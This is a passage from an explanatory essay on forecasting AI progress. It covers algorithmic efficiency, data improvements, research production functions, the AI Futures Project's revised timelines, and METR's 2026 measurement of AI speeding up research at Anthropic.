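Some evidence suggests that the study understates scale dependence. It treats mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at only 10²⁰, so the two estimates can't both be right.

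The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Forethought thinks the gain from training models to reason probably depends on scale too, because a small model that never solves a problem gives reinforcement learning no successes to build on. Gundlach's team measured the gain from the transformer across a wide range of compute, but no one has yet done the same for reasoning training.

### How much comes from better data

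Better data could explain gains that architecture doesn't. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the gains that growth in compute doesn't explain. Companies have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often model-written text, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can inflate measured efficiency gains. DistilBERT, a 2019 model, kept 97% of the ability of the larger BERT and used about 3% of its training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

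Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known model recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text was worth a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for the same change in recipe.

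The improvements overlap here too. Multiplying the two factors gives 44, but changing both at once gave a 1.57-fold improvement a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

These results may not carry over to large models. A small network can absorb only a limited amount, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb almost everything and may do better with more text of lower quality. Forethought cites research in which the advantage of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Most of the collections that Patel and Han used also come from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much developers can gain by selecting text better.

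According to Ho, models improved a great deal over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Data explains this improvement, but the transformer can't, because an advantage that increases only with compute would have barely grown that year. Beren sees signs that changes to the algorithms themselves have also started to matter more, including working reinforcement learning and new designs at DeepSeek and Google, though the reinforcement learning became possible partly because better data had already produced capable models.

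### If compute stopped growing

Suppose that training compute stops growing and that only the scale-independent part of the reconstructed gain continues. That part is 12% of the total in logarithms:

2.1^0.12 ≈ 1.09

Efficiency would then improve by about 9% a year. A hundredfold gain would take about 52 years, compared with about six at 2.1-fold a year. Better algorithms would need over a century to close the 15,000-fold gap between Cotra's medium-horizon anchor and the largest training run that electricity would allow.

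This is probably too pessimistic, because the 12% leaves out most improvements in data. If the unexplained factor of 6.5 also came from scale-independent changes, the yearly gain would be a factor of about 1.29 instead of 1.09. Patel and Han measured a higher yearly gain, 1.57, when comparing methods at a fixed amount of compute. Even at that rate, a hundredfold gain would take about ten years.

The calculation also attributes the transformer's whole advantage to growing compute, although part of that advantage would have appeared without any growth. Forethought used figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate that, if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would still have improved 155-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. But nearly all of that gain comes from the one-time switch from LSTMs to transformers, so developers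 would need another invention as good to repeat it.

Gundlach's study shows that the methods developers adopted work best with a lot of compute. A deeper objection is that developers may have looked for such methods because they expected to have more compute every year. A company that plans to train a model ten times larger has little reason to fund work on an idea that helps only small ones. If compute had stopped growing in 2015, the same researchers might have worked on getting more from a fixed amount of compute, and the record would then show larger gains that don't depend on scale.

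Developers took up some improvements when growing compute made them valuable, which fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes multi-query attention, a memory-saving method published in 2019. It offered little to the small models of the time and became important once models outgrew their chips' memory. Similarly, Kaplan's mistake did almost no harm at first, and the Chinchilla team corrected it fairly soon after training runs became large enough for it to matter.

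The objection would be stronger if universities and hobbyists had found large gains on their fixed budgets. They have had good reason to look for them. In the nanochat breakdown, better learning algorithms account for only a fivefold gain in seven years, which suggests large gains are hard to find. But the 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2's level of prediction suggests the opposite, unless much of it came from better use of chips. Small groups also have far less money than the leading companies, so their results don't show what those companies could do if they had no other way to progress.

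Forethought adds that scale dependence makes the past a less reliable guide to the future, in both directions. Each level of compute may open up a new set of useful methods. If so, stopping compute growth at a very high level could leave researchers with many more undiscovered methods than stopping it in 2015 would have.

### Smooth curves and large discoveries

Genewein and colleagues attribute efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach's reconstruction, by contrast, suggests that 72% of the gain came from a single change of architecture.

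Part of the disagreement is about how to count improvements. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written that AI companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and very occasionally tenfold. It takes about 13 improvements of 1.2-fold to equal one of tenfold, even if none of them overlap. Most of a company's improvements could therefore be small, while most of its progress comes from a few large ones.

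A smooth trend in efficiency can't settle whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, because it could come from either a steady flow of new ideas or a single discovery whose advantage grows with compute. After the switch to transformers, for example, their advantage over LSTMs grew steadily as compute grew. Scott Alexander and others correctly describe progress as smooth when they cite it as evidence that no new paradigm has interrupted the trend, but a few rare discoveries and many chips could have produced the same curve.

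Capabilities have improved a little less smoothly. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores of leading models and found that the rate of progress roughly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year on their scale. They link the faster progress to reasoning models, although these arrived several months after it began. The evidence for an acceleration is weak, since the same method found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

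If most of the gain came from a few discoveries, forecasts based on ideas should depend less on how many insights researchers find and more on how often they find a very large one. Gundlach's study identifies two large changes in 11 years. If such changes arrive at random, that count is compatible with a true average of anywhere from one every 18 months to one every 45 years (a 95% interval). An insight's importance also depends on when someone measures it. The gain from the transformer was a factor of about six at 10¹⁵ FLOP and several hundred at 10²², so judging each idea by its first results would badly underrate some of them.

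The main consequence for compute-based forecasts is that a slowdown in compute would slow progress more than the usual calculation predicts. Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and slows to 1.5-fold once budgets stop rising. The usual calculation assumes that algorithmic progress is independent of compute. Algorithms would then keep improving 2.1-fold a year, so effective compute would grow 3.15-fold a year and rise a thousandfold in about six years. If 88% of the algorithmic gain instead slows in proportion to compute, algorithms improve only 1.3-fold a year, and the same rise takes about ten years.

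## Models in which effort and compute produce ideas

If slower growth in compute also slows the improvement of algorithms, forecasters can't safely extrapolate either trend alone. The Median Group assumed a constant rate of insights, and Cotra assumed a steady fall in the compute required. Both patterns come from decades in which universities and companies kept adding researchers and chips. Some economists and forecasters therefore model the research itself, so that progress slows when effort stops growing and speeds up when AI does part of the work.

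### The research production function

A research production function is an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort, compute and the stock of past ideas. Many models of AI progress start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

*Ȧ* = *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when new methods halve the training compute needed for the same result. *Ȧ* is how much *A* rises each year, and *L* is the amount of research labour.

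The exponent *λ* sets how much adding researchers helps. If it is 1, twice as many researchers find improvements twice as fast. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.

The other exponent, *β*, sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If it is 0, the same team raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is positive, each doubling takes the team longer than the last. Suppose that *λ* is 1 and that 1,000 researchers double efficiency in the first year:

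| *β* | Years for ten doublings with 1,000 researchers | Researchers needed in year ten to keep doubling efficiency yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 23,000 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 512,000 |

With a *β* of 1, the second doubling takes a fixed team two years, the third takes four, and the tenth takes 512. While the hiring continues, efficiency doubles every year in all three cases, so the efficiency figures alone can't distinguish them until the hiring stops and their growth rates diverge.

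If effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, the equation settles into a simple relationship:

growth of efficiency = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth of effort

Each growth rate is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The ratio *λ* ÷ *β* is the return to research. If effort triples every year, a return of 1 means that efficiency also triples every year, and a return of 2 means that it grows ninefold.

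In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated how much harder ideas had become to find in industries from farming to semiconductors. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so the return to research on chips was still very high. The return was much lower in the American economy as a whole, where research effort had to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

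In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the return on research effort in software. One of their better-documented cases was Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change in thousands of games. Their estimate for Stockfish was about 0.8, which means that doubling the research effort makes the program about 1.7 times as efficient. Some of their estimates for other software were above 1, but the records of research effort are poorer for those cases.

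Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that allow a rough calculation for AI. Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Weighting staff by a third and chips by two-thirds gives:

2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3

Research effort has therefore roughly tripled each year. If algorithmic efficiency has also tripled each year, as the 2024 estimate for language models suggests, the return to research is about 1. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the return is about 2.1. If growth in effort then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, efficiency would grow 1.5-fold a year with the lower return and 2.3-fold with the higher one. Forecasts from these models therefore depend on the uncertain estimates of past algorithmic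 progress, and also on an estimate of past effort.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Jones's equation contains only labour, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training runs of its products. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly feed into a released model.

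Forecasters disagree about what would happen if the number of researchers rose tenfold and the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same. Some expect the extra researchers to spend most of their time waiting for chips. Others expect them to design smaller experiments, stop failing runs earlier and write more efficient code. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, adds that companies with vast amounts of labour could move to kinds of research that need less compute.

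Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is zero if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and large if either can easily replace the other. A common equation for total research effort *R*, with labour *L* and experiment compute *E* weighted equally, is:

*R* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

With *E* fixed, it gives these results:

| *σ* | Effort with ten times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
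|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | No limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6× | No limit |

The last column matters most if AI systems become researchers, because a company could then run millions of them. If *σ* is below 1, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can't raise research effort above a fixed ceiling until someone builds more chips.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate *σ* from what AI companies buy. Companies that can easily swap one input for another should use more of whichever becomes relatively cheaper. Whitfill and Wu compared researchers' pay and the price of compute with the amounts of each that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. They estimated a *σ* of about 2.6, which means that compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

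They then allowed for the growing size of leading models. An idea for a large model may need a large test, so a company with ten times more chips can't run any more experiments if each one is also ten times bigger. When they measured compute by how many of these larger experiments it could support, the estimate fell to about zero. The data come from only four companies, and the estimate depends on how large an experiment must be for its result to be trusted at full scale.

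Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They doubt anyone knows the right form of the equation, because it depends on how AI researchers differ from human ones. They would rather measure directly how much research speeds up each time AI improves.

### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a research production function to Cotra's approach. He still based the compute requirement on the brain, and his best guess was that AGI would take about 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of the early 2020s. In his model, systems trained with about 10,000 times less effective compute could already do 20% of the tasks AGI could do, and the share would rise gradually to 100% as effective compute increased.

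The model divides software and hardware research into many tasks. Humans do some of them, and AI does a growing share. This division of labor and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers determine the total research effort each year. The model uses an equation like Jones's to calculate how much that effort improves software efficiency. More efficient software raises effective compute, which determines how many more tasks AI can take over.

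If effective compute grew 10.8-fold a year, the rate in Alexander's example, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take just under four years without help from AI. It takes less time in Davidson's model, because AI that does half of the research tasks shortens the time until it can do the rest.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's settings gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. Newer figures bring the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, which fits a later rerun that gave about 2030. A feedback loop in a model magnifies errors like his, because faster early progress automates research sooner, which speeds up everything that follows.

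In 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, which places a similar model inside a whole economy. Its AGI requirement also comes from effective compute and the biological anchors. The main addition is that people in the model decide how much of the economy's output to spend on chips and research, based on what they expect AI to earn. As AI takes over more work, output grows and pays for more compute, so the model calculates the growth of compute instead of taking it as an input. With Epoch AI's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034.

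Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to act more slowly than the loop through research. A company can use a better algorithm within months, but it may need years to build a chip factory. Neither model solves Yudkowsky's problem. If the brain is a poor guide to how much compute AI needs, a better model of research only helps predict how quickly the world would reach the wrong amount of compute.

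### Extrapolating time horizons

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. In December 2025 the group released a model that keeps the research production function and effective compute, but estimates what AGI requires from METR's measurements of AI time horizons instead of from the brain. The group argues that results on real tasks are now better evidence of what AGI requires than any comparison with the brain.

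The simplest form of the method needs a current time horizon, a doubling time and a target:

months left = doubling time × log₂(horizon needed ÷ horizon now)

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of about 2.3 hours. If a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, were enough to automate programming, the horizon would need to double another 9.8 times. That would take until spring 2031 at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, or until late 2028 at the four-month rate that better fits recent models.

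The AI Futures Model first forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it had to fire all its software engineers to do so. Kokotajlo has asked whether this requires a time horizon of one month or 100 years, measured at an 80% success rate. The 100-year horizon is 1,200 times longer, but reaching it takes only about ten more doublings, or three and a half years at four months each. As with Cotra's compute requirement, exponential growth means that even a huge error in the target changes the forecast date fairly little.

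The doublings may also get faster. If AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, the horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen under ordinary exponential growth. The project therefore prefers a curve in which each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. If the next doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months.

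With Kokotajlo's other settings of December 2025 unchanged, replacing the faster curve with an ordinary exponential moved the forecast for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. Using the recent four-month doubling time with that exponential brought the forecast back to 2030. The argument for the faster curve is theoretical, and a few years of data can't easily distinguish such a curve from a one-off acceleration. Kokotajlo leaned towards a one-off acceleration at the time, because companies had just begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning and could not keep increasing that spending at the same pace.

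The measurements also have problems. The people who timed METR's longest tasks were generally more skilled than those who timed the short ones. METR's way of fitting the curve can lower a model's measured horizon when the model improves on some tasks. Each doubling also requires longer tasks, which cost more to create and time. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have practically given up by 2027, and METR's warning in May 2026 about horizons above 16 hours shows that the method is close to its limit.

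The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times higher than METR's figure on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times lower than METR's figure on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. The two estimates differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or nearly six doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, a forecaster who picks the wrong kind of task gets a date about two years off.

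A constant gap between METR's tasks and companies' internal work would delay the forecast without changing the trend. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. The length of the real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. But Redwood Research saw no rapid growth in the gap. The OpenAI record covers only four months at one company, but if the slower growth continues, forecasts that rely on METR's tasks will be too early.

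### What research taste does

A company that automates all its programming still can't run more experiments than its chips allow. The AI Futures Model therefore also includes research taste, which is the ability to choose good research directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company runs, and taste determines how much progress it gets from each.

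The model includes an estimate of how much taste varies among people. In its August 2026 settings, the best researcher at a company gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. An AI that improved from the median to the top would therefore roughly quadruple the value of each experiment without any new chips. The model also uses taste to address the dispute over experiment compute. Adding workers soon stops helping because chips are limited, but better judgement makes the existing chips more productive.

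After the Automated Coder, the model's next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the taste of the best human in the field and makes human researchers unnecessary. A later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project defines AGI this way and describes its translation from research ability to general ability as "very rough".

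Whether progress then speeds up depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast ideas become harder to find. In the median case of the December 2025 model, if only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. If the first took six months, ten would take 13 years. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, so ten would take about 19 months. The newer model gave a 38% chance that doublings get shorter at all, and a 17% chance that they shorten at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model. More compute and faster coding would add to research speed in every case.

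The research production function strongly affected the dates. The model behind *AI 2027* implicitly assumed that software doesn't become harder to improve. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. Correcting how the model treated AI's help, including fixes for both mistakes, moved the date for a superhuman coder about two years later. Counting experiment compute as an input added another year. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added a year, as did new estimates of other quantities. In total, the date moved five years later, to December 2031.

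In the same update, the model with Lifland's settings predicted an Automated Coder in late 2030. He then moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. The project suggests trusting a trend for about as long as it has lasted, which for time horizons is six or seven years, so the later part of such an interval comes mostly from judgement.

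### The revisions of 2026

The project updated its forecasts three times in the following year. Its first two updates moved the median dates for the Automated Coder closer:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Most of the change in April came from new models. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they stayed on the faster trend that had begun in 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that brings the date about six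 months closer.

In August, Lifland and colleagues gave the most weight to a new measure called coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no help at all. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

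5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The full model gives earlier dates, partly because AI speeds up progress along the way.

Estimates of the current uplift vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought its study was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay Kokotajlo's date by only a year, to spring 2029. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it by 21 months.

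The third measure was the revenue of leading AI companies, and all three gave similar dates. The authors found this encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because they chose the settings for all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fit their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

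In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and they later raised this to 75%. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The blog Second Thoughts objects that the figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centres, while the estimated uplift from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue, a sign of real usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

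The authors disagree more than the table shows. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070, although they used the same model and knew the same facts. When a reader pointed out that the gap between the forecasts was not closing, one of the authors agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". From August on, their dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so a delay caused by a law or an agreement to slow down would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

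The November update changed the forecasts much more. METR had just reported that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings had given this less than a 4% chance. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

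They reached these dates in several ways, including:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

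The earliest date is the least convincing. Selecting simulations that were very unlikely under the model tends to favour those with extreme settings, and in the typical selected simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The dates moved later when the authors also required a modest 1.2-fold speed-up in May. They had not worked out why the model had been wrong and described their analysis as highly preliminary.

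### Objections to the November forecast

The update relies heavily on METR's report, which has many redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was missing too much. Cotra, who now works at METR and is alarmed by its findings, agreed that the public debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

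Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, uses the research production function to challenge the update. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experiment compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, each chip they use for experiments becomes more valuable, so a sensible company would buy more of them. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast, according to one model. Tadepalli expects experiment compute to matter about as much as help from AI.

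Tadepalli also questions the staff reports. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported uplift reached 12 in October 2026, and an uplift of about 7 would be enough for AI's help alone to explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli calculates that a company with an uplift of 7 would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its AI.

The arithmetic fits a *λ* of about one half. Firing 98% leaves one researcher in 50, and because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, 50 achieve only √50, or about seven, times as much as one. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's own researchers answered a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. By the same arithmetic, losing 40% of the staff corresponds to an uplift of 1.3.

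Tadepalli estimates that an uplift of this size would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%, but thinks the true figure is somewhat higher. The survey probably understates the total. Tadepalli says OpenAI asked its researchers to compare the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 would contribute. OpenAI's researchers may also gain less from AI than Anthropic's.

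Part of the forecast holds despite these objections. Lifland and colleagues point out that if the recent pace continued, with no further acceleration from AI, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive by the end of 2027. That calculation doesn't depend on whether AI or extra chips caused the faster pace. But the cause affects how long the pace can last, because a company can't keep increasing its experiment compute at twice the usual rate for many years.

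The step from an AI that dominates AI research to one that dominates every expert field is harder to defend. Tadepalli argues that this step may require data from outside AI research, which would be slow to collect, and that METR's findings provide no evidence about it. The project had already called this part of its model very rough, and its 35–65% range reflects some of that uncertainty.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone deliberately slowed development. He also thinks much of the update was overdue, because AI companies had been describing a similar pace for months.

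## Whether AI doing research ends the old trends

The number of discoveries people made each year in the past depended on how many of them were working, how quickly they worked and how many experiments they could run. If AI changes any of these, the old yearly rate stops applying, even if each new idea takes as much effort as before. Suppose a field is missing 40 insights and finds two a year, so it needs 20 years. If AI doubles the pace after five years, the field needs only 12.5 years in total. A forecaster who counted the missing insights correctly but assumed the old pace would be off by 7.5 years.

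In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the research and development that the company measured, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own. These shares don't measure how fast the work goes. If researchers mostly wait for chips, AI could lead nearly every task and hardly shorten a project.

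### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed directly in a study of Anthropic that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to the study's summary. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff surveys, figures on spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews.

The main estimate is that scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale as Ho and colleagues did. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

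The result depends on models that outsiders can't test. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate hadn't changed apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they explain why it has lasted. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one:

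2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

AI would therefore progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, the factor Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast.

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam similarly attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

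OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. Its internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. iXBT reports both figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two periods overlap, which would hide part of any acceleration, but a larger gap would be likely if AI had doubled the pace of research at every leading company.

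METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some of Anthropic's growth rates had risen further shortly before the study ended, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived.

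The supporting evidence from staff is hard to interpret. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Records of code don't depend on self-reports, but they have other problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that the increase still implies coding agents more than double a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

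METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said the size of the effect is hard to determine. He defended the redactions by saying the missing details could help other companies go faster. Without those details, readers largely have to trust the 80% figure.

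### From test tasks to real work

The trend in time horizons has continued too. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the horizon of public models is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon now reaches up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

OpenAI's records give shorter times for the work its researchers actually hand over. OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish a task without help:

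| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of tasks in writing the software that serves a finished model to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a person a long time to fix.

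A low success rate limits how much time an agent saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task by hand if the attempt fails. At a 79% success rate, the task takes about 1.1 hours of the researcher's time on average. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, and at 25% it takes 2.75 hours, which saves only 15 minutes.

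Naam thinks such records should replace the benchmark trends. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, and the estimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. He accepts that part of the gap was expected, because METR times skilled programmers who don't know the project, and a specialist may finish the same task up to ten times faster.

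Even a hundredfold gap, if it stayed constant, would shift a forecast by only about seven doublings, or just over two years at METR's current rate. Naam's argument therefore depends on his claim that the gap is growing.

OpenAI's own percentages suggest that the answer depends on the success rate a forecaster chooses. Taking the middle of each range of task lengths and fitting the kind of curve METR uses gives these rough horizons:

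| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The agents finished more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Each month's curve passes through only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong.

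The tasks may also have changed. OpenAI warns that its researchers may hand over different work as the agents improve. The percentages understate the progress if researchers hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks on which the agents fail.

The 80% horizon is probably the better guide to when AI will replace researchers altogether, since an unsupervised system has nobody to catch its failures. The 50% horizon may be more relevant for forecasting how much AI speeds up human researchers. In October the median researcher at OpenAI spent $2,400 a day on agents at list prices, which suggests that agents can be useful even if they fail half the time.

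### When acceleration would sustain itself

AI can double the pace of research once without continuing to raise it. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. We can't tell from METR's result whether Anthropic has reached it, because the company was also adding compute.

The condition for it multiplies three quantities:

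return to research × effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the one from the research production function, and Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimate the last quantity at 6.5 from the way scores rise with training compute. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They had almost no data on the middle quantity, so they calculated how large it would have to be:

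1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

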